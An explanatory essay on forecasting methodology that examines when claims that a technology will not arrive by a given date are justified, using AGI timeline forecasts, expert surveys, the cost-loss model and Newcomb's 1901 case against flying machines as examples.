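# When is it justified to say a technology will not arrive by a given date?

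## What it means to rule out a technology by a date

Planners often need to know whether a new technology will exist by a certain year. An electricity company choosing power stations for the 2040s must judge whether fusion will be available, and a health ministry in an epidemic must judge how soon a vaccine could come. Forecasters sometimes tell them that the technology will not arrive in time and that the plan can leave it out. This is an *exclusion claim*, a claim that the probability of a stated development happening within a stated *window* is below a *threshold*. The window is a period with fixed start and end dates, and the threshold is the probability below which the development counts as ruled out, for example 1%.

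In AI, claims that a technology will not arrive by a given date currently coexist with forecasts that contradict them. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, though definitions differ. Later that month, Bouchard lowered the figure to significantly less than 1 in 5,000 and extended the window to the end of 2034. About five months later, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a probability of roughly 60% in *Automating AI Research* that an AI system able to build its own successor without human involvement will exist by the end of 2028.

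The two forecasts concern different events, and both could be correct, since an AI system might learn to train a better AI system and still be a very bad psychotherapist. But the views of AI behind them cannot both be right. Bouchard holds that a system that cannot adapt from a small amount of data cannot do research as a human does. If that is true of the systems of the next few years, Clark's forecast will be wrong and AGI will not arrive in that time.

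### Impossible, not by this date, not shown to be coming

People who say "it won't happen" can mean different things. A perpetual-motion machine is impossible at any date because it would break the laws of thermodynamics. A crewed landing on Mars within the next three months would break no law of nature, but it will not happen because the flight takes longer than that and no crew has set out. Someone who has read the case for expecting a cure for Alzheimer's disease by 2035 and found it weak has learned only that nobody has shown that a cure will arrive by then.

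If a technology is impossible, it will not arrive by 2035 or any other date. But failing to show that it is coming does not show that it will not arrive. The arguments offered so far may be bad even though their conclusion is true. There may also be no arguments yet, because the people doing the work have not published or have not yet had the idea they need.

Bouchard's post shows how easy it is to slip from "not shown to be coming" to "not by this date." One of its arguments is that AGI would need to see, that AI models cannot yet learn from video the way language models learn from text, and that this is an unsolved research problem. If this is all correct, the chance of AGI by 2032 can be no higher than the chance that somebody solves the video problem by then. If that chance were below 1 in 1,000, the argument would be enough to rule out AGI by 2032. But in a footnote Bouchard denies claiming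 that a solution within seven years is extremely unlikely, and writes instead that "we have no idea when it will be solved." Someone who has no idea when a problem will be solved has no grounds to reject an estimate of 20%, or 50%, so the argument is too weak to rule out AGI by 2032.

Bouchard is arguing against the view that more computing power and data will take present systems most of the way to AGI, and the post offers other grounds besides this one. The argument may well succeed against that view. If it does, it removes one reason to expect AGI by 2032, but it doesn't give a reason to put the probability at 1 in 5,000.

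Showing that nobody can rule out AGI by 2032 does not show that it has a 10% chance of arriving by then, let alone a 60% chance.

### Degrees of belief, and how evidence should move them

A probability for AGI expresses a *degree of belief*, or how strongly a person expects AGI to arrive given what that person knows. It cannot measure how often AGI arrives, because AGI will arrive once or not at all. A person who gives AGI a 1 in 5,000 chance thinks $1 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $5,000 if AGI arrives and nothing otherwise. A person who gives it a 60% chance thinks $3,000 is fair.

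A degree of belief can still be better or worse founded, and one place to start is with past cases. A *base rate* is how often events of a given kind have happened, and the *reference class* is the set of past cases used to calculate it. Suppose a laboratory announces a new kind of battery, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that shops will sell it within five years. The forecaster could count all the batteries that laboratories have ever announced, or only those in which a large manufacturer had already invested. The two base rates may differ a good deal, and arithmetic can't settle which one to use. The problem is harder for AGI because there is no earlier AGI to count. Any base rate has to come from some other reference class, such as ambitious research goals in general, and the estimate can depend mostly on which class the forecaster chooses.

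*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred different events and about ten occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Very small probabilities are hard to check this way. Suppose a forecaster gives "1 in 5,000" to each of a hundred independent events whose true chance is 1 in 100. There is still about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of them happens. A good record over a few dozen cases is therefore very weak evidence about whether 1 in 5,000 was right or fifty times too low, so the number has to be judged by the argument for it.

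What new evidence should do to a degree of belief is the subject of Bayes' rule. Its simplest form uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

*odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio*

The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the observation is if the development is coming, divided by how probable it is if the development is not coming.

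The forecaster in the battery example might start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learn that nobody has begun to build a factory for the battery. The chance of seeing no factory at this stage might be 30% if the battery were going to reach the shops in time, and 90% if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 30/90, or one third, so the new odds are 1 to 27, a probability of about 3.6%.

The missing factory cuts the probability by nearly two thirds, but not below a threshold of 1%. To get there from 10%, the forecaster would need a likelihood ratio of 1 in 11, which means observing something 11 times more probable if the battery is not coming than if it is. To reach 1 in 5,000, the ratio would have to be about 1 in 555. Several weaker observations can together be enough, since their ratios multiply, but only if each adds new information. Finding that nobody has ordered machinery for the factory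 would add little, because the missing factory already makes that likely.

Bayes' rule also shows why it is a mistake to treat "not shown to be coming" as an exclusion. Suppose the forecaster learns that a magazine article promising the battery was badly argued. Articles about batteries that will arrive are badly argued about as often as articles about batteries that won't, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds stay about where they were. If the article had earlier raised the forecaster's estimate from 10% to 30%, discrediting it returns the estimate to 10%, not to zero.

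All of this requires numbers. The ones in the battery example were invented, and for many technologies nobody has better ones.

### Deep uncertainty

Researchers who study long-term policy have a name for this condition. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research organisation RAND, define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

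1. the conceptual models that describe how the main forces shaping the future relate to each other;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a current summary, keeps the same structure but replaces "analysts" with "experts or stakeholders". For questions about dates, only the disagreements over models and probabilities matter, since two people can disagree about whether AGI would be a good thing and still agree on when to expect it.

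AGI forecasting fits the definition well. In January 2026, Colbourn (2026) argued in *AI Risk timelines*, from an aggregate of public forecasts, that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving that year. In the discussion that followed (which the forum also shows under the heading *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*), one commenter put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. The second estimate is more than a thousand times lower, even though it covers a period ten times as long. Some of the gap comes from disagreement about what "AGI" means, since participants disagreed about whether the aggregated questions described AGI at all. But much of it comes from disagreement over which model of AI progress to use, and there is no agreed procedure for settling that.

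Lempert and colleagues advise planners to test possible actions against hundreds to millions of scenarios and look for actions that do reasonably well across most of them, rather than tune a policy to a best guess. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) warns that predictions made under deep uncertainty can often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. An exclusion claim is a prediction that removes scenarios from the set that planners test. If the claim is wrong, planners will not have checked how their plan performs in the future that actually comes.

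Some developments can be ruled out even under deep uncertainty, because people who disagree about the right model may still find that every model under consideration gives a low probability. Suppose three groups of experts, each with its own model, give a development probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.5%. The highest estimate is fifty times the lowest, and the groups may never agree, but at a threshold of 1% they all rule the development out. If the estimates were 0.01%, 3% and 20%, the group with the lowest could not rule it out on behalf of the others without first showing that their models were wrong.

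### Evidence-based and assumption-based exclusions

An exclusion claim is an *evidence-based exclusion* if the probability that the technology arrives by the date stays below the threshold when reasonable alternatives replace the claim's undefended premises. It is an *assumption-based exclusion* if that probability is low because of a premise that no observation supports.

A gardener who says that an acorn planted today will not shade the roof within three years is making an evidence-based exclusion. The gardener may have assumed ordinary soil and rain without defending either assumption, but the claim holds anyway, because even with the best soil, the wettest springs and the fastest-growing oak on record, the tree would not shade the roof in three years.

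The same gardener might say that the house across the road will not come up for sale within three years, because the owners love it. The gardener puts the chance of a sale low only by assuming that they love the house, and has almost no evidence about their future feelings or circumstances. A new job, an illness or a divorce would each be enough to put the house on the market. If about one house in twenty on this street is sold each year, then without special knowledge of these owners, the chance of a sale within three years is about 14%, far above any sensible threshold for ruling something out.

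The house may well stay off the market, as most houses do in any three years, and the gardener will then look like a good forecaster. An assumption-based claim is poorly supported, but it can still come true. People keep making such claims partly because most radical developments don't happen within a short period, whatever reasons were given for expecting them not to.

Confident predictions that a technology will arrive can have the same defect. If someone gives a technology a 90% chance of arriving by 2030, but the chance falls to 15% under another reasonable growth rate, then their confidence depended on which growth rate they chose.

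Exclusion claims about technology tend to rest on a few grounds, each of which can support either kind of exclusion, depending on how much of it somebody has observed. The simplest is a long run of failure. If capable people have tried for decades without success, the next few years will probably go the same way. Others appeal to physical limits or lead times (the shortest time in which a necessary step, such as building a plant or testing a drug, can be done). Some forecasters list many necessary steps and multiply their probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) does this for AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Other claims rest on progress that looks too slow to cover the remaining distance, or on the absence of achievements that ought to come first. Many people also cite expert opinion. Bouchard, for example,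 notes that the median forecasts of AI experts and of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) put AGI after 2045. But a median is only the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, so it doesn't show how likely arrival is before 2032.

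## Stating the claim: the event, the window and the threshold

Scoring an exclusion claim requires knowing what counts as the event, who will judge whether it happened, when the window opens and closes, and how probable the forecaster thought the event was. Forecasters often leave out at least one of these, even when they specify the others carefully.

### Kapor's bet against the Turing test

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a bet about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) records Kapor's side as "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

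Kapor and Kurzweil's bet had to define the Turing test, because some versions are much easier to pass than others. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and with the AI model GPT-4.5, and the participants took the model for the human 73% of the time. Kapor did not lose the bet as a result, because he and Kurzweil had agreed on a much harder test. Under the rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), three judges each interview the computer and three people, for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges also have to rank it as at least as human as two of the three people.

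The bet was still open in October 2025, when the community on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Barnett (2020) had posted the question there as *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

Kapor and Kurzweil defined the event and how to judge it well, but they were less careful about the date. "By 2029" could mean before 2029 starts or before it ends. Barnett used the later deadline, and AI moves fast enough that the extra year could decide the bet.

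Kapor and Kurzweil also didn't state a probability. Taking an even-money bet implies only that Kapor thinks a pass is less likely than not. Someone who put the chance at 1% should be willing to risk $99 to win $1. So if Kurzweil wins, the bet won't show whether Kapor had ruled out a pass or just thought it somewhat unlikely.

### How definitions move dates

In late July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028. To qualify, a single system has to pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, solve puzzles about ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. In spring 2026, the experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. To count as AGI, a system had to be on sale and cost at most five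 times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It also had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.

The definitions explain only part of the difference of about 22 years, because different people answered the two questions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, suggests that Metaculus draws people who are unusually interested in AI. A better comparison is between two Metaculus questions. The harder one, about the "first general AI system", includes a test of robotics. Metaculus forecasters expected that system in October 2032, about four years after the weak version.

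The Institute's date is also conditional. It asked its panel for the probability that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year, assuming that this happens. The median expert gave 80% for the agreement. On the assumption that it comes, the experts put 25% on its coming by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying gives roughly the unconditional figures:

- by 2039: 80% × 25% = 20%
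- by 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 80% × 75% = 60%

On these figures, the overall probability reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The sums are rough because they combine medians from separate answers. But they still imply a chance of about one in five that AGI arrives in the 2030s, so "median 2050" does not mean that these experts rule that out.

Under a looser definition, the event may already have happened. In early October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. It was a small online poll, so it is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Still, anyone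 who tells those respondents that AGI will not arrive by 2032 will have to specify which definition of AGI they are using.

Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000, using a very demanding definition of AGI. The system must learn from as few examples as a person needs, be at least as reliable as a person, adapt as well to new problems and have equally good new ideas. A system could fall short on all four and still put many people out of work, so a labour ministry could accept Bouchard's estimate and learn almost nothing from it about the jobs market.

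Making a definition stricter doesn't always fix this. 80,000 Hours argues that Metaculus's harder definition is too strict because it includes robotics, so an AI that could do most remote office jobs might fail to meet it. It also calls the definition too loose because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific insights, so an AI that could do neither might pass. The right definition matches what the planner is worried about.

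### Every task and every occupation

Forecasts of what looks like the same event can differ by more than half a century depending on how the event is described. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part.

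One survey asked some researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told that the question was about feasibility, not adoption.

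The table shows when the combined forecast reached 50% in each survey. The 2016 survey's date for full automation comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which puts it 122 years away. AI Impacts published the 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026. The dates for that survey come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

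| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do the surgeon's job. If so, full automation should arrive by the time high-level machine intelligence does, or only slightly later.

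Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made automation seem further off. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

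The gap matters for exclusion claims because it also appears at low probabilities. The 2023 forecasts gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027, but did not reach 10% for every occupation until 2037. A company that planned as far as 2035 and ignored anything below 10% would have had to plan for machines that can do every task but could have ignored machines that can do every occupation, although these might be the same machines.

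### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. They gave half the researchers fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked how likely the event was by each date. They gave the other half fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 34 years away when the years were fixed and 17 years away when the probabilities were fixed.

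Grace and colleagues had seen the same effect in earlier surveys. They don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

An exclusion claim gives the probability that a technology will arrive by a fixed date. Asking experts for that probability produces later forecasts than asking them when the chance will reach 10%, so their answers tend to sound more sceptical. A forecaster relying on expert opinion should ask both ways. If the probability falls below the threshold only when the question fixes the date, the exclusion depends on a choice of wording that nobody has defended.

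Surveys like these are also poor at measuring very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The researchers who were given fixed probabilities and asked for dates never said when they thought the chance would reach 1%, so any 1% date read off their curves depends mostly on the shape of the curve.

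People unused to probabilities may also write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. Grace addresses this worry in *FAQ*, a defence of the surveys' methods, arguing that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes policy, but that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. That seems right. Rough estimates can still show that there is no consensus among researchers that AI with these abilities is far off, but a planner can't use them to tell whether the chance by a given year is 0.2% or 2%.

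### Who decides whether it happened

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks. The Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario. But it had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030.

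Bouchard noticed the mismatch, and titotal explained why it matters in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance, that the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, and that the panel would wrongly declare it 20% of the time if progress had been slower. The chance that the panel declares rapid progress is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. The expert should therefore answer about 36% when asked about the panel's verdict, even though they think rapid progress itself has a 23% chance.

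Asking for a percentage of panellists makes the question even harder, because the best answer depends on how the Institute scores it. In titotal's example, the best answer is about 35% if the Institute penalises the squared error and 20% if it penalises the absolute error. Hardly anyone would work this out during a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question.

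The distortion is worst at the low probabilities that exclusion claims need. A forecaster who gives an event a 0.1% chance, but expects a panel to declare it by mistake 5% of the time, should put the chance of a declaration at about 5%, fifty times higher. So to rule something out at a 1% threshold with a panel as judge, a forecaster first has to show that the panel would declare it wrongly less than 1% of the time.

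The Institute corrected its report, which now describes the 23% as a share of panellists. It defended asking how the panel will vote, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and without a judge nobody could score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of the Institute added that the method separates a stubborn panellist's own views from what the group will say, and argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's findings. titotal accepted that the questions must be scorable, but proposed asking first for the plain probability and then, separately, how the panel will vote. Asking both questions is better, because it shows what people believe and still gives the Institute something to check.

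Bouchard's main objection, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), was that even the slow scenario assumes very fast progress. It includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard thinks the chance of AI reaching even that level by the end of 2030 is well below 1 in 1,000. But a panellist who agreed could only choose "slow" as the closest match, and their answer would look the same as that of someone who expected the slow scenario in full. A question meant to test claims that a technology will not arrive by a given date therefore needs a "none of these" option.

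People who bet on a claim can also agree on who will judge it. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AI, required this in the terms he published for a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The judges can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. A task counts as achieved if AI could do it at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so the sceptic can't win just because nobody had a commercial reason to try.

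### Writing the claim out

An electricity company might hear that "fusion won't be ready for the 2040s". A forecaster could turn this into a claim that somebody can score:

*The probability that a fusion plant delivers at least 100 megawatts of net power to a public grid for 30 days in a row, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2039, according to the grid operator's records, is below 1%.*

"Net" excludes plants that consume more electricity than they produce. Thirty days is long enough to exclude a brief demonstration. The grid operator keeps the records anyway and has no stake in the forecast. A forecaster who meant only that fusion will be too expensive to compete should write a different claim that includes a price, since a plant could run for thirty days and still lose money.

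The fixed dates keep the deadline from moving. People can repeat "Fusion is more than ten years away" for decades, and the ten years start again each time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoids this by giving many of his predictions as "no earlier than" a stated year, so readers can check them when that year comes.

### Where the threshold comes from

The 1% threshold in the fusion claim is a convention. Whether 1% is low enough to ignore depends on what the company would do differently if it took fusion seriously, and on how much it would lose by ignoring fusion.

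Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to buy cold storage for a vaccine that may arrive within the year. The storage costs $1 million. If the vaccine arrives and the ministry has nowhere to keep it, the delay will cost $200 million. Write *C* for the cost of the precaution, *L* for the loss it averts and *p* for the probability that the vaccine arrives. If the ministry buys the storage, it pays *C* whatever happens. If it doesn't, it loses *L* with probability *p*, an average loss of *p* × *L*. Ignoring the vaccine is cheaper on average only if

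*p × L < C*, which means *p < C / L*.

Here the threshold is 1/200, or 0.5%. If the chance of a vaccine is 0.8%, a forecaster who rules out anything below 1% will tell the ministry that the vaccine won't arrive. The ministry will then save $1 million but take on an expected loss of $1.6 million. Meteorologists use the same rule, the *cost-loss model*, to decide when a forecast of frost or flood is worth acting on.

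The rule assumes that the precaution averts the whole loss. If the storage would prevent only half of it, the ministry should use $100 million instead of $200 million, and the threshold rises to 1%. The rule also assumes that the ministry must decide now. If it could install the storage in a month and the vaccine trials would give three months' warning, it could wait without ignoring the possibility that the vaccine arrives.

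People with different costs and losses need different thresholds, so a forecaster should give the probability and let them compare it with their own thresholds. "Ruled out" without a number is no use to someone whose threshold is 0.01%. A planner who accepts a probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 for AGI by the end of 2032 should still buy a precaution that costs less than a thousandth of the loss it would avert.

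The same arithmetic applies to confidence that a technology will arrive. Suppose the electricity company is so sure of fusion that it wants to skip building other power stations. If those stations cost 1 and the blackouts they would prevent cost 200, it can skip them only if the chance of fusion failing to arrive is below 0.5%. The company therefore needs to be more than 99.5% sure of fusion, so a 90% forecast is far too low.

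The rule stops being useful when someone sets *L* extremely high. If the loss is a trillion times the cost, the threshold is one in a trillion. No forecaster can tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in a billion, so almost any precaution would pass. The planner then needs another test, such as whether the same money would prevent more harm if spent on a better-understood danger.

### Three official ways of ruling things out

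Official bodies also have to say when they can ignore a possibility, and they place the burden of proof on different people.

In its Sixth Assessment Report (2021), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out", because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave. It marked that outcome as low confidence and gave it no probability. Some ice-sheet models allow a fast collapse, and scientists don't have the observations to reject them. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who wants to drop the 2-metre case, but "cannot be ruled out" does not mean likely. Without a probability, a port authority has nothing to compare with *C*/*L*, though it can still check whether it could raise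 its sea wall later if the ice sheets began to collapse.

Nuclear regulators sometimes allow an exclusion, but they set a high standard for it. Under the reactor design standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), designers must ensure that accidents leading to a large or early release of radioactivity are "practically eliminated". The IAEA allows that term if the conditions for such an accident are physically impossible, or if they can be considered "with a high level of confidence to be extremely unlikely to arise". The plant's designer and operator have to convince the regulator of this. A low calculated probability isn't enough by itself, because the calculation may have left something out, so they must also show which features of the plant prevent the accident. This is close to an evidence-based exclusion, since the regulator wants both a low probability and good reason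 to think the accident would still be very unlikely if the model contained a mistake.

AI developers use "cannot rule out" as a reason to add safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would seriously help someone trying to make biological or similar weapons. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level.

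OpenAI was describing what a model could already do, not predicting when something would arrive. But it had put the burden of proof on showing safety, since it needed evidence that the ability was absent before it could go without the extra controls. This approach is weaker than nuclear regulation because OpenAI also wrote the rules, ran tests and interpreted the results, whereas a nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator. "Cannot rule out" is also vague, since it could describe a probability of 2% or 60%. OpenAI confirmed the level within a month, but that does not mean the phrase should be read as "probably" the next time a company uses it.

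A planner can use the cost-loss rule to decide who should bear the burden of proof for a forecast about a technology. If a precaution costs 0.5% of the loss it would prevent, anyone who wants to skip it has to show that the technology has less than a 0.5% chance of arriving by the date, which takes strong evidence. If it costs a third of the loss, anyone who wants to buy it has to show that the chance is above a third, and a sceptic may only need to show that the case for the technology arriving is weak.

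## Telling evidence from assumption

A claim can state its event, dates and threshold precisely and still rest on a guess. To find out whether it does, a forecaster can take the argument apart in four steps:

1. List the premises, including any that the argument needs but nobody has written down.
2. For each premise, ask what somebody has observed that supports it.
3. Replace each unsupported premise with its strongest rival and work out the probability again.
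4. Note when each piece of evidence will go out of date.

Suppose an electricity company receives a memo ruling out fusion before 2040. The memo gives three reasons: nobody has ordered a reactor vessel, a survey found that engineers expect fusion after 2050, and the writer thinks costs will fall slowly. Only the missing order is an observation about fusion. The survey shows what engineers believe, and they may believe it because they share the writer's view of costs. The scoring scheme for AI forecasting systems in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) rewards keeping observed facts, other people's forecasts and the forecaster's own inferences separate. It also rewards not counting connected reports, such as five newspaper articles about the same survey, as independent support.

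A rival premise is strong if informed people hold it for good reasons and accepting it would change the answer. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) describes a way to find such premises by having a language model state each point of disagreement as a neutral factual question with two contradictory answers. For AGI, they are easy to find. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), some experts expect further scaling of present systems, with AI helping in the research, to produce AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s, while others expect fundamental limits to delay it until the 2050s or later. Anyone who is sure that AGI will or won't arrive by 2035 because of one of these premises should work out the probability again assuming the other.

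It helps to replace premises one at a time and then together. If a fusion plant needs both cheap magnets and a quick licence, assuming only cheap magnets may leave the probability of finishing the plant by the given date at 0.1%, because a slow licence would still delay it. Assuming both might raise the probability to 5%.

Some evidence also goes out of date sooner than other evidence. Tungsten's melting point will be the same in 2039, but the statement that nobody has ordered a reactor vessel would no longer be true if someone ordered one.

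### Newcomb's case against the flying machine

An argument against flying machines by Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his day, suits this test because he gave detailed reasons, most of which people at the time could have checked. *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901, concluded that a machine able to carry even one person would require "some new metal or some new force". Newcomb returned to the subject in *The Independent*, in an article that Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903. One newspaper's summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, called the outlook from his standpoint "very gloomy". Orville and Wilbur Wright made their first powered flights eight weeks after the second article.

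Newcomb combined the two articles into one chapter of *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields of Popular Science* (1906), where he wrote that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air, and that this had been demonstrated as completely as any physical fact could be. He gave no date, but he thought success would need something like a material a hundred times as strong as steel and a new force to exploit it, or a way to reverse gravity. A planner who trusted him would have ruled out flight for at least ten years.

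His argument needs these premises:

- When a flying machine gets bigger, its weight grows faster than its wing area.
- A machine for a person would be an enlarged copy of a smaller one.
- Steam or electricity would drive it.
- Its wings would need a stiff, light metal that nobody had.
- It would fly so fast that nobody could land it safely.

Newcomb asked his readers to imagine a flying machine small enough to fit in a watch case and strong enough to carry a button. If an inventor doubles every dimension, the weight rises eightfold (2³) but the wing area only fourfold (2²), so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. This geometry is correct. Newcomb also observed that no flying bird weighs as much as a person. He inferred that the smallest possible machine would fly first, and that it would carry "nothing heavier than an insect".

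By the time he wrote that, a much larger machine had already flown. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, successfully flew a model in May 1896, according to the history *Samuel Pierpoint Langley*. The model had a steam engine and wings nearly 14 feet across.

No observation supported Newcomb's premise that a machine able to carry a person would have to be an enlarged copy of a small one. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could change the design as the machine grew, in effect joining many small machines together. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, Newcomb called this "quite true" and said that his law applied only to machines of the same design. He then asked how anyone would combine the forces of ten thousand small machines, but didn't try to answer. He didn't work out how Bell's point, the strongest alternative to his premise, affected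 his conclusion.

Even an exact copy could fly with a good enough engine. The lift on each square foot of wing rises with the square of the speed, so a copy with every dimension doubled can hold itself up by flying 41% faster (√2 ≈ 1.41). Its weight and drag are then eight times as great, so it needs about 8 × 1.41, or 11, times the power. Newcomb estimated that an engine enlarged in the same way would deliver between four and eight times the power. His law therefore does show a shortfall in engine power per pound, which people could measure by testing and weighing engines, but Newcomb gave no figure for it.

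Newcomb also left out petrol engines. In 1901 Alberto Santos-Dumont won a prize in Paris with a petrol-driven airship that flew 3½ miles out and back in half an hour, according to an early account on Today in Science History. The flight showed that a third kind of engine was already working in the air two years before Newcomb's second article, though it did not prove that a winged machine could fly, because an airship floats.

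In 1901 Newcomb specified a metal that, in a sheet 20 metres square and one millimetre thick, would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Such a sheet contains 0.4 cubic metres of metal, so the density could be at most 2.5 tons per cubic metre. Aluminium comes close, at about 2.7, but a sheet that thin would bend. Newcomb assumed that the wing had to be a solid sheet, but glider builders were already stretching cloth over light wooden frames braced with wire. These structures are stiff because of how their parts fit together.

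The premise about landing came from a similar choice of wing. Newcomb reckoned that a slightly tilted plane ten feet square could hold up a person at a few hundred feet per second, and he saw no way to stop at that speed without falling. At small angles, lift is roughly proportional to the wing's area, its tilt and the square of its speed. A wing with five times the area and five times the tilt could therefore carry the same load at a fifth of the speed, or 60 feet per second (about 40 miles an hour) instead of 300. The larger wing adds weight, so a real machine would have to fly somewhat faster or have an even larger wing. People had also been landing gliders for years. *Chanute Experiments*, by the engineer Octave Chanute, describes how his gliders' operators kept their balance with small movements of the feet and needed larger movements only when landing.

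Newcomb's other evidence about landing was that Hiram Maxim, whose machine had lifted itself off its rails, never continued the experiment. Inventors also stop when they run out of money, so Maxim was nearly as likely to stop if the landing problem could be solved as if it could not.

Under the rival premises, Newcomb's argument supports only the conclusion that big machines need better engines than small ones. That might rule out a flying ocean liner for some time, but it doesn't rule out a machine for one person. Newcomb's geometry was sound, but his exclusion rested on an assumption. A reader in October 1903 would still have had reason to doubt that flight was close, because Langley's full-size machine had just crashed on launch. Giving flight a 20% chance within ten years would have been reasonable then, even though the outcome went against it.

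Langley had been too confident in the other direction. After his model flew, he wrote in an article excerpted by Library of America (2013) that he had finished "the demonstration of the practicability of mechanical flight" and that others could develop it commercially. But a model with nobody aboard could not show that a person could balance or land a full-size machine. In December 1903 his full-size machine crashed again.

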